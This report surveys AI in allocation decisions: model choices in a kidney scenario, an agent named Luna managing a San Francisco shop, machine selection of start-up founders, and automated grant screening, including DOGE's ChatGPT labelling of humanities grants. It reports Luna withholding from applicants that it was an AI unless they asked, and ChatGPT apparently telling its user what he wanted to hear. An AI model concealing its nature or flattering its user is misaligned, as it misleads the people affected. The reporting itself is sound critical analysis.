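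The people surveyed applied a version of the principle that people should get what they deserve, while most models gave each patient an equal chance. This doesn't make the models wrong, since a defender of lotteries could accept all of their reasoning, and a majority view among the people surveyed doesn't prove that blame should decide who gets a kidney. But a hospital might be surprised if a model agreed that a patient was responsible and then recommended a lottery.

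Models do not always prefer a draw. The scenario made the two patients medically equivalent, which removed the main reason to prefer one. In a similar 2025 study by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely chose to flip a coin. Two models in the kidney study also differed from the rest. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

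The models also assigned much less blame to Patient B if Patient B had no easy way to learn about the health risk, while people's judgments hardly changed. Among models without step-by-step reasoning, the share choosing Patient A fell from 37.4% when Patient B knew the risk to 12.6% when Patient B had no access to the information. This favors patients from communities where good health advice is scarce. A lender could similarly distinguish a borrower who ignored clear loan terms from one who never received them, though the study didn't test whether models would do this in credit decisions.

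### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, made the more alarming claim that GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then gave each outcome a number, called its utility, that best explained the choices. They calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another by comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries survived.

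If that is right, the model was using nationality as a criterion, which isn't in any of the four families. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models made more consistent choices, which is evidence that the answers weren't merely random.

But this kind of calculation can turn a modest preference into a large ratio. Suppose that saving ten times as many people adds 1 point of utility, and that the model also adds 1 point if the people are Japanese rather than American. One Japanese life is then worth ten American lives. If saving ten times as many people adds only half a point, the same preference produces a ratio of 100 to 1. A model whose utilities depend little on the number of people will therefore seem to value nationalities very unequally.

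Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in a 2025 paper that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. When they let GPT-4o express no preference, it usually did. Forced choices are still worth testing, because a refusal to choose could hide a bias that would appear in a real emergency. But an allocator that must choose between equal claims can draw lots, as most models did with the kidney. The exchange rates are better evidence of how models answer when a prompt rules out a tie than of a settled ranking of human lives.

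### How Luna hired its staff

Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. In April 2026 it put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop, Andon Market, with $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose what to sell, set the prices and opening hours, and recruited people to work there.

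Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers.

The criterion was presumably whether someone would do the job well, and Luna used retail experience as a proxy, as many human shop managers do. Retail experience shows whether someone has used a till, but not whether they will arrive on time. Luna rejected the students, so it will never find out whether any of them would have been good at the job. It also made too few hires for anyone to judge whether it chose better or worse than a human manager would have.

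Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being run by AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Luna might be right about that. Most applicants in the Philippine call-center experiment chose an AI interviewer when they could, but a short interview with an AI system is a much smaller commitment than working for one. If good applicants would have turned down the job because their manager was an AI, they had a strong interest in knowing that before they accepted.

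Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay and legal protections. When it launched the shop, the company wrote that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

### The attendance rule and the dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before making the hire, according to TechFeed, which summarizes a report by the technology site The Decoder. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. At that rate, the worker would have been due a formal warning after about four shifts if none of the late arrivals were excused.

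Luna lost track of the handbook. AI agents can consult only a limited amount of text at once, so they have to store older material and look it up again, which Luna didn't do. The day after the shop opened, it also lost track of the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

Reports differ on how Luna handled the lateness. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says Luna routinely forgave the worker, while Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes escalating warnings and extra training. Both could be partly right, because TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

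In August, Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A company employee told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

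Andon Labs described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, though it acknowledged having to remind Luna to act. The reminder brought back a forgotten rule, but it also asked whether the employee was "really the right fit". That wording suggests that they may not be, and language models tend to pick up on such hints. Luna's own first proposal was closer to the handbook, which called for a formal warning before dismissal. The earlier warnings may have satisfied that rule, depending on how formal they were.

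The decision mixed two criteria. Applying the handbook meant judging the worker on recorded conduct, while answering the question about fit meant predicting how they would perform. A poor attendance record is relevant to both, and it is stronger evidence than most of the proxies lenders and employers use because it measures part of the job. Consistent enforcement also matters, because a worker whose manager overlooks 11 late arrivals could reasonably conclude that punctuality isn't very important.

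The lost handbook is a simpler explanation for Luna's leniency than its slight resemblance to the behavior of the models in the kidney experiment, which held patients responsible but refused to let that affect the choice. An employment rule also differs from a judgment about a patient's past because the worker could have avoided dismissal by arriving on time.

Outlets disagree about which model Luna was using at the time of the dismissal. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but TechFeed and The Star, which quotes Andon Labs' announcement, name the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is therefore better supported, though Luna may have used Sonnet 4.6 earlier.

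Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests the dismissal wasn't peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that stronger models are better managers. If the replay included the human reminder, it tested whether a model would agree to dismiss someone when its employer raised the possibility, not whether it would notice the problem unaided.

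The evidence comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. But the company has also published details that make its agent look forgetful and easily led, which a simple advertisement would probably leave out.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He is more worried about later models, because developers are increasingly training them to pursue goals ruthlessly. A more ruthless agent in Luna's position might not need a reminder, and an ordinary employer might have no one review its recommendation.

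## Predicting which company founders will succeed

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies with money from institutions and wealthy people, and profit if a company later sells for a high price or lists on a stock exchange. Unlike lenders, which need most of their borrowers to repay, these firms can lose money on most of their investments and still do well. A new company may have no product or revenue, so investors mostly judge its founders. They want people who are able, honest and persistent enough to build a large business, and many investors admit they rely on gut feeling.

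### Rare, slow and uneven success

In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) studied the files of a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 companies between 2015 and 2021. The firm analyzed 366 of them in depth, scoring each on its team, market, product and prospects for a sale or more funding, and invested in 114. It showed some ability to pick the stronger companies, since 32% of those it backed went on to raise more than $10 million, compared with 15% of those it analyzed and turned down.

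The team score predicted whether a company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise more than $10 million or survive. The product and market scores predicted those later outcomes better. An investor's opinion of a founder may therefore partly predict what other investors will think of that founder.

Returns were uneven. Among the 63 investments in companies that raised less than $10 million, the typical one was worth what the firm had paid for it. But the sale of one company returned almost 70 times the firm's investment, which raised the average from about 1.4 to 2.5 times the money invested. Missing a company like that costs an investor far more than backing several that fail. Investors also learn slowly, because a start-up typically takes 8 to 12 years to reach a large sale or stock listing.

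### Algorithms compared with investors

In 2022 Diag Davenport, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Chicago, tested whether investors make avoidable mistakes. According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, the data covered 16,054 start-ups that had been through accelerators (programs that train and support new companies). Davenport trained a model on companies from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), concludes that about half the investments were predictably worse than readily available alternatives and cost investors more than $900 million.

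Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's source, the commercial database PitchBook, describes companies as they are now, not as investors saw them at the time. The model might therefore have used information that became available only after a company began to succeed.

*Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses a French government survey of founders who had recently registered a company. The survey covers 121,936 companies, and tax records show how each one performed. The researchers trained a model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then used it to predict five-year revenue for 37,353 companies founded in 2010. The model used answers about things like age, education and hiring plans, so it couldn't recognize a famous founder by name.

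Venture capitalists backed 120 of the 2010 companies. The 120 that the model ranked highest failed less often and included more top performers than the 120 that were backed. Lyonnet and Stern estimated what investors would have earned from the model's picks, because most of these companies never sold them shares. By these estimates, investing only in the model's top 1% would have roughly tripled the average return, while dropping the lowest-ranked tenth of the actual investments would have added only 9%.

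Investors may not be able to achieve much of that gain. Jang and Kaplan point out that the French data doesn't show which companies investors considered, and a profitable wholesaler may not want to sell shares. When Lyonnet and Stern replaced the investors' choices only with companies in the same industries and places, the estimated gain fell to 50%. But the model could also tell good companies from bad ones among those that investors had backed, all of which had wanted the money.

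Investors often reply that in meetings they notice things no database contains. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport says they insist that one must "see the passion in the eyes of the founder". If that passion predicted success well, the French investors should have had an advantage over a model that never met the founders.

### Language models and anonymous founders

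A language model's training data may include what happened to a founder's company. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,000 anonymous profiles of American founders to try to keep models from relying on this information. Most of the founders started their companies between 2010 and 2018, and the profiles describe their education and careers before then. The researchers removed names, employers, places and dates, and replaced each university with its world ranking.

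The 810 founders counted as successful had companies that sold or listed at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. The other founders' companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A founder who sold a company for $50 million in its sixth year fits neither definition, so the test leaves out many of the harder cases.

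To check the anonymization, Chen and colleagues asked two models to identify 300 of the successful founders from their profiles. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which could search the web, identified 77.0% from the original profiles and 15.1% from the anonymized ones. DeepSeek-R1, which couldn't, identified 17.2% and 1.3%. Nine models then predicted which founders had succeeded. Precision is the share of a model's picks who succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that the model picked.

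| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Picking everyone | 9.0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |

When GPT-4o was given profiles that hid only the founder's name, its precision rose to 45.8%, probably in large part because it could identify the founders. Even anonymous profiles allow some hindsight, because they give the founder's industry and a model trained on recent text has information about which industries grew in the 2010s.

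*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) suggests that career histories contain only limited information about which founders will succeed. Ihlamur's conventional statistical model for the same data had a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 22.2%. Adding features that a language model had extracted from the written profiles did not improve it. Ihlamur writes that most founders who succeed look almost identical to those who fail.

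*PHBench* (2026) uses companies' launches on the website Product Hunt to predict which will raise a Series A, usually their first large round of venture capital. Only 0.78% did. On a measure where a random ranking would score about 0.008, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.034 and a simple statistical baseline scored 0.044. The best system scored 0.126 on validation data but only 0.037 on the final test. Stronger language models have appeared since, but they would have to work from the same limited launch records.

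### A profitable model that is usually wrong

Outside the test, only about 1.9% of comparable American start-ups succeed by the VCBench standard. In the test, the founders DeepSeek-V3 picked succeeded more than six times as often as founders overall. If its picks still succeeded six times as often in a population where 2% of founders succeed, 12% of its picks would succeed and 88% would fail.

Among 10,000 founders, 200 would succeed. If the model finds 3% of them, as it did in the test, it picks 50 people, of whom 6 succeed and 44 fail. Suppose an investor puts $1 into each pick, and each success pays back $20 and each failure nothing. The investor spends $50 and gets back $120. Fifty founders chosen at random would include one success on average and return only $20.

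The same prediction provides very little information about a particular founder. Of the 9,950 founders the model rejects, 194 (1.95%) will succeed, so a rejected founder's chance of success is almost the same as it was before the prediction. A founder the model picks will still probably fail.

Chen and colleagues warn that the sixfold advantage may not hold at the real success rate, though it could also be larger. If the model picked the same shares of future successes and failures as in the test, it would choose about 6 successes and 22 failures, so nearly four in five of its picks would fail. But those shares are based on only 42 picks among the 9,000 founders, and 24 of the 42 had succeeded.

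Several models appear to do better than leading venture capital firms, which back successful companies 2.9 times as often as the market average. The comparison favors the models because they could select any founder in the data, while firms have to persuade sought-after founders to accept their money.

### Funding as a cause of success

A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the result it forecasts. Investors' money lets a founder hire people and survive a bad year, so a record of past successes is partly a record of who received funding. Suppose founders in groups A and B are equally able. In both groups, 10% of funded founders and 2% of unfunded founders succeed, but investors have favored group A.

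| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share funded in the past | 50% | 10% |
| Past success rate | 6% | 2.8% |
| Success rate if investors now fund all of A and none of B | 10% | 2% |

A model trained on the past success rates would rate group A more than twice as promising. If investors followed it, the gap would grow to five to one and the model would seem to have been right, but the refusals themselves would have made the refused companies less likely to succeed. This problem differs from selective labels because everyone can see what happened to the companies that investors refused.

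The choice of target can make this worse. *PHBench* predicts funding directly, and VCBench counts a company that raises $500 million as a success even if it later collapses. Lyonnet and Stern avoided using company sales and stock listings as their main target because venture capitalists help to arrange them. Revenue is a better choice, since companies earn it with or without investors. Funding can also raise revenue, but that should have favored the companies investors chose over the unfunded ones the model preferred.

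### Gender, university and connections

The French study also compared the founders whom investors backed with those the model ranked highest.

| | All new companies | Backed by investors | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

Male founders, elite graduates and Parisians succeeded more often on average, but investors exaggerated the difference. Lyonnet and Stern found that investors backed elite graduates about three times as often as their companies' predicted chances of being sold or going public justified, Parisians about twice as often, and men 1.4 times as often. These figures may be underestimates, because past funding also affects which companies are sold or go public.

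Lyonnet and Stern suggest that investors look for people who resemble the winners they remember. They quote Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator: "I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg."

Human investors also use these proxies. Given one company that investors had backed and one they hadn't, a model that used only the founders' age, gender and education could tell them apart 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate investors would rely on the same traits. The revenue model relied less on the traits investors favored, but women's share of its top 120 was still only half their share of all founders.

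Connections are another common proxy. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at firms that make substantial use of AI. Some firms give founders points for having gone through an accelerator or having well-known backers. One ignores founders' traits and relies on the record of their earlier investors. This keeps gender and university out of the model, but it still penalizes founders whom investors with strong records overlooked. Other firms hide gender or give elite degrees less weight.

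Some founders have started editing their websites and profiles to include keywords they think the software looks for. Several investors see this as resourceful, while others have added checks to catch it.

### Funds that say an algorithm chooses

QuantumLight, co-founded by Nik Storonsky of the financial company Revolut, is the best-known venture capital firm that uses AI to choose investments. Axios (2025) reported that decisions for its $250 million first fund would be "entirely in the hands of an AI". Sifted's *Revolut CEO raises $250m for AI-powered VC firm QuantumLight* (2025) adds that the firm's model had recommended all 17 of its investments so far.

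Raison's *Quantum Light* (2026), a promotional page from a company that sells access to the fund, describes a larger role for people than Chasing Paper's *The Storonsky Experiment* does. According to Raison, the model shortlists the top 4% of companies, and a team of experts investigates them and always makes the final decision. In Chasing Paper's account, the model approved an investment in a company called Mesh, and people mainly checked the model's findings. The two accounts are compatible if people rarely overrule the model, but neither gives the number of shortlisted companies that people rejected.

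QuantumLight invests in companies that are already growing, using data such as staff numbers, web traffic and the quality of earlier investors. This is easier than judging a founder who has only an idea. Raison repeats the claim, based partly on tests with past data, that QuantumLight's model outperforms the top 10% of funds. The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026) notes that the first fund is far too young to show whether the model beats the market.

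Smaller funds make similar claims. Crowdfund Insider's *D3VC Fund I Update* describes 19 companies "chosen by AI" and reports an 18% gain in 18 months, based on the fund's own figures. More than 90% of the companies had venture capital or significant individual backers, so the selection may partly reflect those investors' judgment.

The interviews by Hellmann and colleagues are better evidence of how firms make decisions, although the firms are anonymous. People make the final decision at nearly all of them, partly because the institutions that supply the money want someone to be accountable. At one of the two exceptions, the investment committee consists of two partners and a model, and it considers a company only if the model approves. The other firm has no committee and invests automatically when several models agree, but only on preset terms and alongside a lead investor.

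Software has more influence over rejections than over approvals. One firm estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. A person at such a firm may approve every investment without looking at most of the founders it rejects.

### Little law for refused founders

Hellmann and colleagues note that venture capital faces relatively little regulatory oversight. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies when a start-up asks a bank for a loan, but generally not when it offers shares to an investor, because buying shares isn't lending. Employment law doesn't apply either, since the founder isn't asking for a job. Investors don't have to tell founders why they turned them down, and founders generally can't sue over disparate impact.

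A civil rights law from 1866 prohibits intentional race discrimination in making contracts, but it doesn't cover sex discrimination. Its best-known recent use in venture capital was against the Fearless Fund, an Atlanta firm that ran a contest offering $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. A federal appeals court ruled against the contest in 2024, and the fund ended it in a settlement. In 2023 California passed a law requiring many venture capital firms to report demographic data on the founders they fund, but it doesn't restrict which founders they fund.

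The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses, but not investment in companies. European founders can ask a fund what personal data it holds about them. They might also argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover an automatic rejection, if it affects them significantly enough. But funds now scan databases for companies that never contacted them, so many founders won't know that a fund considered and rejected them.

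## Machine screening of research and arts grants

Research funders also have to judge work that hasn't been done yet. Unlike most venture capital firms, they invite applications, publish their criteria and ask experts to score the proposals. The experts' time is limited, so some funders have tested whether software can screen out weak proposals before the experts read them. In 2025 the US government used similar tools to find grants on subjects it disfavored.

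### Screening biomedical proposals at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for biomedical grants of up to €1 million and funds about one in 20. About 200 outside reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 proposals go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening step that the foundation added before the reviewers see the proposals.

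Three small language models read the full text of each proposal, without personal details about the applicants. The foundation trained the models on earlier proposals and their reviewers' scores. Each model puts a proposal in a bottom, middle or top class, and the foundation flags it only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on past selection committees then check each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to the reviewers after all. Two of the three are versions of the same model and probably make many of the same mistakes, so requiring all three to agree is less strict than it would be with three unrelated models.

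In 2022 the foundation ran the screen alongside its normal process without acting on the results, so it could see how the flagged proposals fared. In 2023 it began removing proposals.

| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 (in use) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Restored by the human checkers | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86, on paper only | 63 |
| Restored proposals that won a grant | 0 | 0 |
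| Removed proposals that would have won | 1 | Unknown |

At the usual success rate, 86 proposals picked at random would have included four or five winners, so the models did identify weaker proposals. The human check is harder to defend. Over the two years, the checkers restored 65 proposals, none of which won. In 2022 they confirmed the removal of the only flagged proposal that went on to win. They also rejected another eventual winner, one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in. Both winners were unlike the projects the program normally funds. The checkers worried that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal would bias them against it.

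Two mistakes are too few to establish an error rate, and the foundation has stopped collecting the evidence that would improve the estimate. Nobody reviewed the 63 proposals removed in 2023, so nobody knows whether any deserved a grant. The foundation plans to add removed proposals to the bottom class when it retrains the models each year. If it removes an unusual proposal by mistake, the models will learn to reject others like it. Sending a random sample of flagged proposals for full review would expose such mistakes. The foundation still uses the screen, and Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that it flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round.

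Applicants cannot appeal against a removal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider a major concern. The foundation can calculate how each section of a proposal affects its score, but this doesn't necessarily produce useful advice. In one example, leaving out the section on ethical and social issues raised the score.

### Trials in India and at Stanford

A 2026 study by Nagarajappa and colleagues of a national funding program in India found that automated screening could exclude promising proposals before any expert read them, according to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy. A screen's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 5% of proposals deserve funding, a screen that rejects every proposal is 95% accurate. Funders need to know the screen's recall, the share of deserving proposals that it lets through.

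Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried ranking proposals instead of removing them. AI agents wrote background analyses of each proposal, and another agent then made more than 1,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals. The lab ranked the proposals from these results using chess's Elo system, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. According to the lab's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, ranking the whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual first round.

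The lab tested the system on more than 200 past applications. The system was as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that the lab had eventually funded. The comparison favors the generalists, because the lab chose its winners from their shortlist. But the agents may have had an advantage too, because an agent that searches the literature on a four-year-old proposal may find papers that the grant paid for, unless someone prevents it. Winning a grant also doesn't show that the research turned out well.

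*Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook from the Research on Research Institute, draws on the experience of funders in several countries. Technopolis Group summarizes the handbook's advice as starting with people and problems rather than technology. At "la Caixa" the problem was overworked reviewers. In 2023 the screen reduced their load by 63 of 493 proposals, or 13%, but checkers had to make 196 brief assessments. Many of the checkers doubted that this was worthwhile.

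Technopolis Group also warns that models may rate research more highly because the proposal is well written. Human reviewers do this too, but a model can apply the same bias to every applicant. This would disadvantage small organizations that can't afford a consultant to polish their proposals, though cheap language models may reduce that disadvantage by helping everyone write fluently.

### How ChatGPT labeled humanities grants

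In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end programs and grants on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to stop funding "gender ideology". The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which supports work in subjects such as history and philosophy, rated its existing grants by how closely they seemed to involve these themes. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over the review. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes what they did, based on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

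The two men, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had no experience of awarding grants. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that NEH staff had considered unrelated to the president's orders. He asked it, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No".

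ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, a project to recover ancient Jewish texts attributed to Moses, and a project on China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Its stated reason for applying the label to a plan to digitize old books with movable flaps was that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A $350,000 grant for a heating and ventilation system was also canceled, Fortune (2026) reports.

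The prompt made such answers likely. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. The president's order concerned grants to "provide or advance" DEI activities, but the prompt used the broader phrase "relate at all", and almost any work about people can relate to diversity. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its reasons, so the explanation could only defend an answer it had already given. Judge Colleen McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by asking the same questions in neutral terms.

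ChatGPT may have influenced the stated reasons for cancelling grants more than it influenced which grants were cancelled. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, many of them for editing the papers of people such as George Washington and Albert Einstein. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". No one had told him that ChatGPT wrote the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

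The people who lost grants couldn't have challenged the reasons ChatGPT generated, because they never saw them. Their letters gave only general grounds, such as that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. After they sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon then ordered it to complete the record, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

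### The ruling on the terminations

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the mass termination was unlawful for three reasons. It violated the First Amendment by penalizing viewpoints. It also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had "blatantly used" traits such as race and sex to select grants, as quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Finally, Congress had never given DOGE the power to decide which grants to end.

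The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. She added that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog. Her ruling establishes that a government agency can't escape liability by blaming its software, whereas *Mobley v. Workday* concerned whether a software vendor could be liable for its customers' hiring decisions.

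McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore reports. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Some of the damage will be harder to undo, because several grantees had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work to meet the conditions of their awards.

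### Palantir and Credal at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services has used AI for a similar purpose. Its 2025 AI inventory lists two tools that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's DEI orders, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds social services, was already using both tools, and the inventory lists the data company Palantir as a vendor for each. Wired reported in February 2026 that the agency also used software from Credal AI, a startup founded by former Palantir employees, to flag grant applications for staff to review.

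Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. HHS gave only two of its nearly 450 systems that label, and neither screens grants, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The label depends partly on whether a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. If staff read only the grants a tool flags, the tool determines which grantees could lose money, but an agency can still argue that flagging alone doesn't meet that test.

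The National Institutes of Health, which is part of the health department and the main American funder of medical research, prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to write their reviews, partly because of concerns about accuracy and bias. Those concerns also apply to a system that searches grants for disfavored themes. No comparable court record shows the department's prompts or how often its tools are wrong.

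### Bad measurements and bad criteria

If each of these tools measured its criterion perfectly, the screen at "la Caixa" would remove only proposals with no merit, and few applicants would object. Fox's screen would have spared the history of plastics but would still have flagged Black women's history and archives of African American newspapers. Greater accuracy would have made it more effective at punishing viewpoints, which the government cannot lawfully do.

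A lawful criterion can also be disputed. The reviewers at "la Caixa" disagreed about the flagged winner partly because some thought its impact would be too local. A foundation may reasonably prefer research that helps patients everywhere or research that helps people nearby. A model can't be used to determine which preference is correct, so the foundation has to choose one and tell applicants which it chose.

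Governments have some freedom to choose too. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the arts endowment to consider decency and respect for diverse beliefs when it judges applications, but the Court warned that the government could not use grants to penalize disfavored viewpoints. A new administration can therefore favor some subjects over others, though it is hard to tell when a priority becomes a penalty. McMahon's ruling concerned grants that the NEH had already awarded, and she had earlier dismissed claims about future funding.

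### How much reviewers disagree

Even when a funder's criterion is lawful and widely accepted, experts often disagree about which proposals meet it. In a 1981 study, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 proposals to new reviewers after the US National Science Foundation had decided on them. It had funded about half. The new reviewers' scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, while coin tosses would have reversed half.

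Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in 2018. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually received funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good applications. Reviewers probably agree more about which proposals are hopeless, but funders that reject nine out of ten have to choose among the good ones.

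The "la Caixa" figures show the same difficulty. In 2020, finalists moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's, while a random shuffle would have moved them an average of 3.97. The foundation's models learn to predict the reviewers' scores, which barely predicted how the panel ranked the finalists, though the interviews may have revealed strengths that the written proposals did not.

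This limits what a comparison with human scores can show. Suppose that the true quality of proposals has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and that each reviewer's error has a variance of 4. Averaging three independent reviewers cuts the error variance to 4/3, so:

correlation between two panels' scores = 1 ÷ (1 + 4/3) = 0.43

correlation between true quality and one panel's scores = √0.43 = 0.65

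A model that detected quality perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.65 with the panel. A model that reached 0.43 would agree with the panel as well as a second panel would, but that is a low standard. A model that reached 0.8 would have learned something other than quality, such as the reviewers' shared preference for famous methods. Training on many proposals can average out the reviewers' random errors, but the model will still learn their shared biases.

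### Partial lotteries

If reviewers judge proposals near the cut-off good enough to fund but can't reliably rank them, a funder can choose among them at random. This is called a partial lottery.

Suppose a funder has money for one more grant. Three reviewers have given proposal A an average score of 6.4 and proposal B an average of 6.2. Each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/3), or 0.82. That is about four times the 0.2-point difference between the proposals. If the funder knows nothing else, the chance that A is really better is only about 60%. The table shows how this chance would change if more reviewers produced the same averages.

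| Reviewers per proposal | Typical error in the difference | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 135 | 0.12 | 95% |

No funder will ask 135 people to read each proposal. Choosing A is still slightly better than tossing a coin, because the chance of being right is 60% rather than 50%. But the expected gain is at most a tenth of a point, and a small shared bias against applicants like B could easily cancel it.

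Funders differ in which proposals they enter in these draws. New Zealand's Health Research Council, which introduced its draw in 2013, checks that Explorer Grant proposals are viable and potentially transformative, then draws among all that pass. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury choose some winners in its *Experiment!* program and drew others from the remaining good proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits the draw to close cases. It uses a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and proposals whose range crosses the funding line can enter the draw.

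In 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of awarding grants of up to £10,000 partly by lottery. Reviewers decide only whether an application meets the standard, and a draw decides among those that do. The academy reported that awards went to a wider range of institutions and to more researchers from ethnic minorities, and it extended the trial. The change may be partly due to who applied, since announcing a lottery could encourage applications from people who expect to lose an ordinary competition. The academy did not run the old system alongside the new one for comparison.

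In a 2020 survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant. None of these schemes has yet shown that a lottery produces better or worse research. A lottery does make this easier to study, because a funder can compare the later work of winners and losers.

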